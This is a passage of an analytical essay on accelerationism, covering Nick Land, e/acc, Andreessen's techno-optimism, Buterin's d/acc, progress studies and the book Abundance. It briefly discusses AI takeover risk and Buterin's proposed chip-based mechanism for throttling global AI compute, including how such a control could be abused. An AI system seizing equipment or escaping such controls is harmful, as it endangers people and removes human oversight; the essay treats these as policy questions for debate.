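The safety camp's critics, and some of its own members, accuse it of helping to create what it feared. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that the Singularity Institute organised in 2010. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) alarmed Musk, who helped to found OpenAI the next year. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In February 2023 Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.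 Writers who group transhumanists, Extropians and the safety camp under the label TESCREAL make a broader version of this accusation.

Defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway. Neural networks began to win important contests in 2012, chips kept improving, and companies such as Google had plenty of money and commercial reasons to invest it. Legg was already arguing with Yudkowsky in 2008 about how to build AI, so he did not need Yudkowsky to persuade him to build it. Anthropic's leaders add that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Yudkowsky rejects that defence. He has said that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances by turning a problem that researchers might have approached together into a contest.

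The charge is strongest against people who funded or founded laboratories, because they added directly to the competition. It is weaker against those who only published warnings, but it still applies, because explaining why superintelligence is dangerous requires explaining why it would be powerful, and an ambitious reader may remember only that part. Nobody knows how many years these contributions saved the developers. The safety camp probably had more influence on who led the race than on whether there was one. The reply that someone else would have done it is uncomfortable for Anthropic in particular, since each company can say this about the others, which leads all of them to go faster.

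### The technologies they would still hasten

Bostrom and Yudkowsky kept most of their enthusiasm for technology. Six years after he came to fear AI, Yudkowsky still complained in *Raised in Technophilia* that the FDA approved medicines too slowly. He cited an estimate that the agency's longer process prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful drugs. A reader objected, fairly, that the estimate left out the worthless remedies that nobody tries to sell because the FDA exists. Yudkowsky had decided that AI was different from other technologies because a single mistake with it could be final, but he had not moved towards the Club of Rome, whose warnings he had grown up opposing.

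He had not become fond of authority either. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, an essay of December 2008, he described himself as "strongly individualistic" and imagined that a good superintelligence would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and finally vanish when people no longer needed it. The 2023 letter likewise exempted most AI research from its proposed pause, and signatories of the 2025 statement can consistently support medical AI or self-driving cars. The views of leaders and the terms of public documents do not show what every supporter thinks. Many of the 2025 signatories had never wanted to live for ever or settle space.

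Yudkowsky and Soares also want to speed up the enhancement of human intelligence, an old transhumanist project, because smarter people might be able to solve the problem of safe AI. Yudkowsky had already called for research on it in December 2002, around the time he recognised his mistake. He asked for at least a hundred million dollars a year to get started and "some way to resolve all the legal problems with the FDA".

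## Acceleration as a natural process: Nick Land, e/acc and techno-optimism

Yudkowsky asked governments to stop the race to superintelligence because he thought people could still decide whether to build it. Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, thought nobody was deciding. In his view, technology and capital had become a self-reinforcing process that needs people only temporarily. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) restated this idea in the language of physics in 2022, and in 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen used it to promise abundance. They all concluded that people should not try to stop the process, but they disagreed about what it would do to people.

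### Land's feedback loop

In 1995 the cultural theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick, and Land became its leading figure. The group mixed philosophy with science fiction, dance music and the occult, and it is often hard to tell whether its texts are arguments or stories.

Nick Land thought capitalism worked by positive feedback, in which a change reinforces itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. Profits pay for machines, better machines bring higher profits, and competition ruins any firm that stops reinvesting. Land saw laws, morals and governments as negative feedback that people had added to restrain this process, much as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets warm. He expected the process to overwhelm them.

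Land started from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari argued that capitalism dissolves old customs and loyalties and then imposes new controls. They wondered whether revolutionaries should push this dissolution further instead of resisting it. Land continued to favor pushing it further, but he lost interest in revolution.

People supply the loop with labour, inventions and wants, but Land thought machines could eventually supply all of these. In a 1993 essay, he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from the resources of its human enemy. The next year he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." FM-2030 and More welcomed new technology partly because they expected to live to enjoy it. Land welcomed it anyway and objected more to human control than to human extinction.

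Read literally, Land's theory leaves out the resources and institutions that growth depends on. A self-reinforcing loop grows only while something supplies it, and in the MIT team's model, which also had such loops, the resources ran out. Capital also needs courts to enforce contracts and states to protect property, so it depends on some of Land's thermostats. His point about competition is harder to dismiss. A company or country that slows down alone will probably lose to those that don't, which is why Yudkowsky wants a treaty.

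Land later disputed the orthogonality thesis that Yudkowsky relies on. He argued that a mind that uses its intelligence only to make paperclips will lose to minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake. But the paperclip-maker also has a reason to become smarter, because that would help it make more paperclips, so competition need not eliminate its goal. The dispute continues in *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*, where the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu discussed accelerationism and orthogonality with Matt Southey, an editor at an AI safety organisation who wrote a doctoral thesis on Land.

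### A critic's word, and a turn to the right

Land's group did not call itself accelerationist. Benjamin Noys, a British literary theorist, gave the word its present meaning in the late 2000s as a term of criticism. He first applied it to French writers of the 1970s, including Deleuze and Guattari, who seemed to think that intensifying capitalism was the way to escape it. Noys objected that this makes workers' lives worse without bringing the end of capitalism any nearer.

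*Nowhere Fast*, a history of accelerationism by the blogger Xenogothic, traces the idea to the bloggers who debated the term at that time, and treats it more as a response to the 2008 financial crisis than as a continuation of 1990s theory. Some of these bloggers adopted the critic's word for themselves, as the left accelerationists did. Xenogothic also quotes the journalist Andy Beckett, who wrote in the Guardian in 2017 that accelerationists want to speed up technology and capitalism either as "the best way forward for humanity" or because "there is no alternative". Land relied on the second reason and Andreessen mostly on the first, while e/acc's founders use both.

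By 2017 Land was living in Shanghai and his politics had moved to the far right. His essay series "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, and the two became the main writers of neoreaction. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* summarises the movement's creed as the belief that liberal democracy is turning into an all-powerful bureaucratic oligarchy and that the cure is monarchy and traditional values. In Yarvin's version of monarchy, shareholders would own the country and appoint a chief executive, and residents could leave but not vote. Land also wrote in favour of what he called "hyper-racism", and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes him as an explicit advocate of eugenics.

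The political scheme has some connection to the earlier theory. Land thought democracy slowed the loop because voters would spend what capital would otherwise reinvest. But if voters can slow the loop, it is not beyond human control, and people can reasonably ask whether they should slow it. If voters can't slow it, it hardly matters who governs. E/acc's founders later faced the same difficulty.

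### How e/acc began

In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism. The name mocked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a joke.

In an online discussion in March 2023, transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), the founders of e/acc described how they met. Jezos, who had worked in physics, said he had once been stuck in a nihilistic mood about the eventual heat death of the universe. He met another anonymous user, bayeslord, and a few others who talked about the meaning of life on Twitter. They bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and what he called the "hall monitor complex" of people who want to control others' lives. Andreessen also took part in the March discussion, seven months before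 he published his manifesto.

Well-known technologists began to adopt the e/acc label. The New Atlantis lists Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official, among those the movement attracted. Some admirers added "e/acc" to their names online. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right. The poll is weak evidence about the movement as a whole, but it is consistent with Jezos's claim that the old culture war had given way to one between acceleration and "degrowth".

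In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. Later that month, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman introduced him as a former Google quantum computing researcher whose company, Extropic, was designing physics-based hardware for AI. Extropic had raised about $14 million in seed funding, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Verdon was therefore arguing against slowing AI down while planning to sell hardware for it. Shortly before the Forbes article, Citation Needed had complained that Silicon Valley's philosophies "all happen to align with their adherents becoming disgustingly wealthy". Verdon's financial interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

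### From heat to markets

In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points they described as "quickly put together".

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more. The founders take this from Jeremy England, a physicist who studied how such "driven" matter behaves. They conclude that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and turns it into entropy.
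2. Life is an example. More organisms use up more free energy, so matter that copies itself spreads, and evolution follows.
3. Intelligence does the same thing faster, because a creature that recognises patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to those most useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence", a view the founders credit to Land in a footnote.
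5. Nobody can steer such a system well from above. Information decays on its way up a hierarchy, planners rely on crude models, and anyone who corrupts the top controls everything below. Control also reduces variety, and a system without variety adapts slowly.
6. People should therefore help the process along. They should let markets find uses for AI, and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, whether or not the minds in them are biological.

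The fifth step restates Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge in engineering terms. Max More used the same argument in 1991 without any thermodynamics, and this version is no stronger as an objection to a rule about one dangerous product. The argument shows that planning is difficult, but the founders still need the physics to show that people should aim for a faster and bigger civilisation.

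### What England's physics shows

England built on a result about systems surrounded by a bath of heat at temperature *T*. Take any sequence of small movements that releases an amount of heat *Q* into the surroundings, and compare its probability with that of the same sequence running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(*Q* / *kT*)

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If the heat released is ten times *kT*, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so changes that give off a lot of heat are very hard to undo. England suggested that matter exposed to a steady source of energy, such as light or vibration, might drift through a series of such changes. At each one it absorbs energy, changes shape and gives off heat, and it cannot easily go back. Eventually it may look designed to absorb energy from that source.

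England's hypothesis about the origin of lifelike order is interesting, but the e/acc founders' first step goes well beyond it. The formula compares a change with its reversal and does not rank possible futures. Firewood would release a great deal of heat if it burned, yet it can sit in a shed for decades because nothing has lit it. England's later work also suggests a more complicated picture. In an experiment published in 2021, he and his colleagues found that a group of small flapping robots settled into patterns in which they jostled each other less randomly, which is not the same as using the most energy.

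Even if matter everywhere did tend to use more energy, it would be hard to derive a policy on AI from that tendency. Banning a technology is as consistent with the laws of thermodynamics as building it. Nor is a process desirable just because it turns free energy into entropy faster, since a forest fire does this much faster than a forest.

In the July 2026 interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Hsu asked Verdon to define the movement. Verdon said that what matters is capturing free energy and using it to maintain and extend civilisation. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they harness, and says he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", or how long it lasts.

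This standard is better because it doesn't favour a fire, which soon burns out. But it removes much of the case for speed. A civilisation that destroys itself with a new technology has a very short coherence time, so someone who accepts Verdon's standard could still ask for a pause. Verdon and Bostrom would then disagree mainly about the facts, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how dangerous it is to stand still.

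### From what happens to what people should do

A reader commenting below the founders' text made the obvious moral objection that something isn't good just because it tends to happen. In the reader's example, a doctor declines to treat your mother's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that she should die and return her nutrients to the soil. Few people would find this persuasive, even if the doctor explained the nitrogen cycle correctly.

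Verdon's replies in the 2026 interview take three forms. He first argues that people must "accelerate or die", because those who slow down will lose to those who don't. This turns the moral claim into practical advice for anyone who wants to survive. The advice may be sound, but it gives people no reason to want a future in which other kinds of mind have replaced them. When Hsu raised this worry on behalf of people who want humans to remain in charge, Verdon replied that every gene and idea competes to persist, and that he was "at peace with all these paths happening", including one with machines that have no connection to humans.

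Verdon also argues that pleasure and pain are poor guides because they are not part of physics. He sees them as only noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, so he would rather measure survival directly. But the value of survival is not part of physics either. Physicists can measure how much energy a civilisation captures, but not whether capturing more is an improvement. Verdon therefore has to defend his choice of goal, just as the effective altruists have to defend theirs.

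Verdon's last reply is that putting humans at the centre of morality is like putting the Earth at the centre of the solar system. But astronomers could test Galileo's view by watching the planets, whereas no observation could show that a joule is worth more than a child's happiness. Verdon also sometimes slips into treating whatever evolved as best. He told Hsu that he favours longer lives, but added that if immortality were optimal, people would already be immortal. FM-2030 and the Extropians, who regarded death as a fault to repair, would have found this view strange in an ally.

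Verdon has the same difficulty with inevitability as Land. He told Hsu that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress", yet he campaigns against those he thinks might stop it. He can reply that a bad government could cause a lot of suffering before it failed. He also uses "hyperstition", a word from Land's Warwick group for an idea that makes itself true, to argue that people who keep imagining an AI disaster make one more likely. But if that is true, people's beliefs and decisions affect the outcome, so it is fair to ask which outcome they should choose.

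### Variety and disaster

The founders of e/acc support their case for freedom with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the more the members of a population differ in fitness, the faster natural selection raises their average fitness. Verdon applies this to companies, policies and cultures, and says that people who want to control AI would "kill variance".

Hsu responded that the safety camp would accept as much variety as possible, provided that somebody reduced the chance of the very worst results. Verdon said this was impossible, because rare, extreme events include great inventions as well as disasters.

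Preventing the worst outcomes sometimes prevents the best ones too, but often people can prevent one without the other. Laboratories keep deadly viruses behind sealed doors, and biologists have continued to make discoveries. This may be harder with AI, because the same ability can be used to design a medicine or a poison. The theorem itself also has a problem, because selection improves a population by letting some of its members fail. That is bearable when the members are start-ups, but Bostrom's objection to trial and error applies here too, because there is only one human civilisation.

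The founders accept some precautions. According to The New Atlantis, Bayeslord wrote that they considered work on aligning AI valuable, calling it "reliability engineering", but wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose. They also doubted that a mindless superintelligence could take over, because they expected conscious minds to have the evolutionary advantage. They gave no evidence for this, and bacteria have thrived even though, as far as anyone knows, they are not conscious.

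### Andreessen's machine that serves people

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and explained it in ordinary economic terms. He argued that trade and specialisation make goods cheaper, which leaves people with money for other things, so entrepreneurs invent new products and hire people and machines to make them. Because human wants are endless, this cycle can continue indefinitely. He expected cheap intelligence and cheap energy to drive each other's growth, and thought the planet could hold 50 billion people or more.

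In Andreessen's version, people are the customers. He wrote that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that "It serves us." His optimism depends on people continuing to own the machines, or at least earning enough to buy what the machines make. Land, by contrast, had expected machines to take over the buying and selling as well, and Jezos and bayeslord wrote that they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

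Andreessen's main reason for expecting this is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. He says it guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle does show that people will have something to do, but not that they will earn a decent wage for it. If a machine can do a clerk's work for less than the price of the clerk's food, the clerk may still have a comparative advantage and be unable to live on it. Hughes and the left accelerationists wanted a basic income partly for this reason. Andreessen rejects one because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

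He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, and he concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one. Nordhaus studied the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, when most people earned their living by working. His figure also leaves out harm to third parties, such as pollution.

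Andreessen is less hostile to government than the early Extropians were. He wants America and its allies to be strong, and says that markets pay for welfare programmes, basic research and defence. But he gives officials no part in deciding which technologies go ahead. Nearly the only check he describes is buyers disciplining sellers by refusing to buy.

### The enemies and the charge of murder

Andreessen fears stagnation most. He blames it on six decades of "demoralization", driven by ideas that include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "the limits of growth", "existential risk" and the precautionary principle. His list combines the ideas of people who have little in common, since Bostrom also feared a permanent end to progress, while the Club of Rome wanted limits on growth.

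Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", open to people on the left and the right. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto supports Meyer at least on the politics, since it names socialism, statism and central planning as enemies. Andreessen also adapted a passage from the 1909 Futurist manifesto by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later supported fascism. In Andreessen's version, technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

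Some critics thought this tone would hurt the cause. Fortune (2023) quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who called such thinking "reactionary futurism" and warned that its contempt for much of society would turn people against growth. The musician Grimes, who moved in the same circles, had told e/acc's founders in March 2023 that they were frightening people into demanding regulation.

The manifesto's most serious charge is that slowing AI causes deaths. Andreessen argued that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and even wartime accidents, and he called those preventable deaths "a form of murder". Max More had blamed drug regulators for deaths in much the same way. Both were right that delay can kill people, even though nobody can identify the victims.

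But calling a delay "murder" assumes that AI will save lives and take none. About 55 million people die each year at the rate Yudkowsky cited in 2000. Suppose, very generously, that AI would have prevented all of those deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A delay therefore makes sense to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a delay would reduce it enough, but not to someone who thinks the risk is close to zero.

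Andreessen does think it is close to zero. In an essay four months earlier, he had argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects machines to develop human resentments, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument, which does not require the machine to be alive. The charge of murder has a simpler problem too, because slowing the largest general-purpose systems need not slow a program that reads X-rays. Someone who accepts that medical AI saves lives can therefore support limits on other kinds.

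### In 2025 and 2026

Andreessen has not backed away from his views. In November 2025 he mocked a post by Pope Leo XIV that asked the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment, though he deleted the reply after criticism. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026). The firm also still features Verdon, who in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) debates Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who prefers to speed up defensive technologies.

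Verdon has spent much of this time on Extropic, which unveiled its first hardware in October 2025. He told Hsu that he had left quantum computing because he thought energy-efficient AI would do more to move civilisation up the Kardashev scale. He also emphasises power more than the 2022 text did. He said the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a company or country far ahead could predict and dominate everyone else. He wants open-source models and many competing laboratories, and he accused Anthropic of being obsessed with a single dominant AI.

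The interview took place just after the US government had restricted Anthropic's most advanced models. Verdon said he was "aligned with" the Trump administration and thought its AI policy had been good so far because it leaned towards deregulation. He blamed the dispute on concentration, arguing that it would not have happened if OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had owned equally strong models. But the episode shows that a government friendly to acceleration may still step in when a model becomes powerful enough, which complicates his expectation that markets will settle such matters.

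Supporters and critics still use the label. Verdon called Garry Tan "a famous e/acc" and said that San Francisco's founders lean towards the movement while Berkeley leans towards its opponents. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, economists who reject growth as a goal, argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that accelerationism is influencing AI development now. They worry most about its "blind faith in markets", which they describe as using an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology. Neither source gives a count of supporters, so it is hard to say whether the movement has grown since 2023.

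Verdon has become somewhat more conciliatory. He gave the interview at a conference in Berkeley, near Yudkowsky's office, and said he had come to debate his opponents and be challenged by them. He is also working with followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes living things as systems that try to avoid surprise. He hopes to publish the physics of e/acc in peer-reviewed papers.

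## Speeding up some technologies before others: d/acc, progress studies and abundance

Vitalik Buterin rejects Verdon's view that nobody can remove the disasters from technological progress without also removing the great inventions. He thinks people often can, if they choose which inventions come first. He called this approach d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay he published six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. The name adapts e/acc, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The basic idea is Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin distrusts central power much more than Bostrom did.

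Buterin accepts most of the case for accelerating technology. Better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy so much in the twentieth century that even the world wars look like brief dips on a chart of it. He also thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he credits people for progress rather than a "techno-capital machine". The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and public funding.

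### Attack, defence and power

Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make attack or defence easier, and by whether they spread power or concentrate it. He uses geography to connect the two. Switzerland could leave most decisions to its cantons partly because mountains are hard to invade, whereas people on the Eurasian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Where defence is difficult, people look for a protector, who may then rule them permanently. Buterin wants technology to provide the protection that mountains gave Switzerland. This history is only suggestive, since mountains have also protected many warlords.

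Indoor air filtering is easy to classify as defensive, because it is hard to see how anyone could use a filter as a weapon. Filters also protect people without a lockdown or anyone's permission. In a July 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others. Airborne viruses spread mostly indoors, where they build up in the air. Filters or ultraviolet lamps might clear a virus particle from a room in a minute instead of an hour, and he guessed that this could cut the 18 to nine or fewer. At nine, the disease would still spread explosively, and tests, masks and vaccines would have to prevent eight of every nine remaining infections just to hold it steady.

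Buterin has helped to pay for this kind of work, largely by accident. In 2021 he received a huge gift of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave many of them to an Indian Covid relief group. He expected the group to get perhaps $25 million for them, but it got about $470 million. Some of the money went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease.

Open model weights are harder to classify as favouring attack or defence, because their effect depends on the target. The weights are the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without asking its developer, which spreads power. Buterin expects defenders of software to win eventually, because developers with an excellent bug-finder will run it before they release their code, leaving attackers little to find. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that nobody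 can patch the human body so easily. Developers cannot recall weights after publishing them, even if the model can help someone design a pathogen.

Buterin therefore doesn't want every model released. In 2023 he suggested that countries might ban research on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, and require developers to open-source the models they were still allowed to build. In all nine of the small online polls he had run, most people preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, noted that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control. Buterin's proposed ban would still give somebody the power to decide which models are too advanced.

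### An emergency brake

Buterin's first essay contained little about how to slow dangerous AI. AI safety advocates objected that the defences he proposed might take fifty years to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. He responded to them in *d/acc* (2025).

He would start with legal liability, so that people could sue when AI caused harm. The defendants might be users, companies that offer a model as a service, or its developers. He also suggested making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would give a laboratory, for example, a strong reason to secure its machines.

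Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a weekly authorisation. Because one set of signatures would cover every machine, the bodies could not shut down a rival's machines while exempting an ally's.

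That design guards well against favouritism, including the exemptions that armies usually get, but less well against blackmail, because each of the three bodies could stop large-scale AI everywhere by refusing to sign. Buterin had told Wiblin only six months earlier that people would try to seize any global mechanism powerful enough to pause AI and use it for their own ends. His weekly signature requirement gives narrower powers than a world government would have, but the same warning applies to it. He calls the requirement a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

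The defences built during the pause would have to last longer than that. Buterin also worries that even a friendly superintelligence would reduce people to pets. He wants developers to build AI as a tool for now, then connect it more and more closely to human brains, so that any eventual superintelligence is partly human. Wiblin compared this to building an aeroplane around a bird, which would only slow the plane down. Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to specify than flight, and that engineers already build AI around something human when they train it on human writing. He admitted that competition might eventually eliminate the human part, and that somebody would then have to forbid the faster, purely artificial kind.

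### Can anyone sort technologies in advance?

Two days after the first essay appeared, Nielsen pointed out that most technologies can serve both attack and defence. Countries with nuclear weapons often call them defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a government can kill people by withholding it. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought the benefits and dangers of technology were too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Owocki's *d/acc Ecosystem*, a proposal for funding defensive technology, also lists deciding what counts as defensive among the hard problems.

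Buterin replied in his first essay that "ambiguity at the edges" does not invalidate a principle. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom or increase it, but they don't conclude that freedom is meaningless. This is a good answer for air filters and bombs, but a weaker one for general-purpose AI, which is the technology he worries about most and one of the hardest to classify.

D/acc is much more convincing as advice about what to fund than as a guide to what to ban, because some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or attacking. A funder needs only a few clear cases, and a mistake wastes a grant. A regulator who wants to ban attacking technologies has to judge the unclear cases too, and a mistake may keep a medicine from being developed.

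People can also misuse labels such as d/acc. Buterin told Wiblin that when he praises a goal, people in the Ethereum community tend to change perhaps 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as serving his vision. AI companies could do the same with the word "defensive". Wiblin thought opponents of technology might also exploit d/acc by always insisting that something else should come first.

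Despite these problems, Nielsen shares Bostrom's view that the order of inventions matters. A missile is less dangerous, for example, if an effective shield was invented first. But Nielsen also thinks there may be "recipes for ruin" (cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe) that no defence can stop. The only protection would then be to avoid discovering them, and d/acc has no method for that.

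Defensive technology also often makes little money. Nielsen observed that Covid vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created. Similarly, a company that sells air filters can't charge the people its customers would otherwise have infected. Buterin thinks that, for $5 billion or less, governments could pay for many useful measures that nobody is taking. He also wants ways to fund public goods without a central planner. In his "deep funding" scheme, jurors compare pairs of projects, competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of others, and the results determine how donors' money is divided. *The political economy of d/acc* (Dourado, 2024) argued that economic history contains many examples of private groups providing public goods. Similar groups might provide air filters, but it is less clear that volunteers could match the money going into AI.

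### Progress studies

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen started from a different fear, which was stagnation. In "We Need a New Science of Progress", a 2019 article in The Atlantic, they asked why some places and periods had advanced so much faster than others, and proposed a field called progress studies to find out. They compared it to medicine because it would try to bring about progress as well as understand it. Cowen had argued since 2011 that America was stagnating, and people in the field usually fear this most. They don't share a political party. Some are libertarians, others are Democrats, and many would rather discuss how to fund laboratories than how large the state should be.

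In April 2020, Cowen and Collison helped start Fast Grants, which promised scientists working on Covid a decision within 48 hours. When the organisers later surveyed the recipients, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time applying for grants, and 78% said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their existing funding as they liked. Scientists who have just received a fast grant may be unusually critical of slower funding, but figures this high suggest a real problem with how governments support science. Supporters of progress studies mostly want government to fund research more boldly and approve good projects sooner, rather than to shrink.

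Jason Crawford, who began writing the blog The Roots of Progress in 2017, has done the most to give the field a philosophy. He calls himself a "solutionist", someone who takes problems seriously and expects people to solve them, and he counts safety as a form of progress. In "How Factories Were Made Safe" (2021), he described how injured American workers once had to sue their employers and prove fault, and often lost. In the early twentieth century, states began requiring employers to pay for injuries regardless of fault, which gave employers and their insurers a reason to put guards on machines. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment relies on much the same incentive.

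It offers no guidance on accidents that nobody survives, and the field disagrees about what to do about them. In 2021, Crawford asked people worried about existential risk to help him find the crux of their disagreement with progress studies. He pictured humanity in a car. Both sides want to reach the destination, but those worried about existential risk think the car is out of control and needs better steering before it goes faster, while people in progress studies think it is already slowing down and should speed up.

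Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young economist, had offered a way to reconcile them in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020). In his model, as people get richer, they value staying alive more than buying a little more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk therefore rises with technology at first and later falls. Faster growth makes the dangerous period worse but shorter, which improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. This result depends on people spending enough on safety in time, which is doubtful if AI becomes dangerous within a few years.

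Cowen argued from uncertainty instead. In March 2023 he wrote that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody had foreseen those of the printing press, and that people should go ahead with it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that not knowing whether something is dangerous is no reason to believe it is safe. Alexander was right about the logic, but Cowen also made the practical argument that a country that stops may leave the technology to a worse one. Crawford adopted neither side's label, writing later that year that neither effective altruism nor e/acc was what people needed to build the future.

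### Abundance

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson made similar complaints from the centre-left in their book *Abundance* (2025). They addressed fellow liberals, who they thought had become better at stopping things than at building them. Democrats often help people buy what they need, for example with housing vouchers, but cities they govern make it hard to build homes. When renters have more money to spend on the same number of homes, much of the help ends up in higher rents.

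Klein and Thompson blame procedure, much of which dates from the environmental politics of the 1970s. Laws that let citizens challenge a motorway can also delay a solar farm. Californians voted in 2008 to fund a high-speed railway between Los Angeles and San Francisco, which planners expected to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020. The state spent years on reviews, land purchases and lawsuits, and by 2025 it was concentrating on a line between two smaller cities in the Central Valley. By contrast, Pennsylvania reopened a collapsed section of the I-95 motorway in twelve days in 2023, after its governor suspended the usual rules. Union members did the work, so strong unions don't necessarily slow construction. But this was an emergency repair to a road people wanted reopened, which is easier than building a new railway across other people's land.

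*Abundance* calls for a state that builds and funds. It praises Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to develop Covid vaccines, in which the government paid for several candidates at once, promised to buy doses and cleared obstacles to making them. It argues that officials should have more freedom to act and less paperwork. The book opens with a picture of 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week and the public shares the profits because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, but it does not explain who would make the companies share them.

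Critics on the left thought this omission typical. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who campaigns against monopolies, complained in the Washington Monthly that the book was unclear about how much deregulation it proposed and said too little about concentrated corporate power. Others argued that large builders hold back new homes to keep prices high, so simpler permits would mainly increase their profits.

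Klein and Thompson answered that different groups obstruct different things. Corporations are hardly weaker in Texas than in California, yet Texas builds far more homes per person, so corporate power can't be the main reason for California's shortage. Thompson also examined an article that blamed big builders for high housing prices in Dallas, and reported that researchers whose work it used did not share its conclusion. Klein and Thompson have the stronger argument on housing, but that doesn't make them right about every industry. A drug company with a patent or a utility that owns the power lines can restrict supply even where permits are easy to get, and reformers can oppose both monopolies and needless reviews.

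### Positions on AI regulation in 2026

In March 2026, Buterin rejected Bernie Sanders's call to halt new AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that he preferred the ability to reduce computing power by 90–99%, and feared that limits on large sites could hurt smaller, decentralised ones. He had also criticised SB-1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with the many opponents who said it threatened open source, but thought a threshold based on training cost would soon be out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

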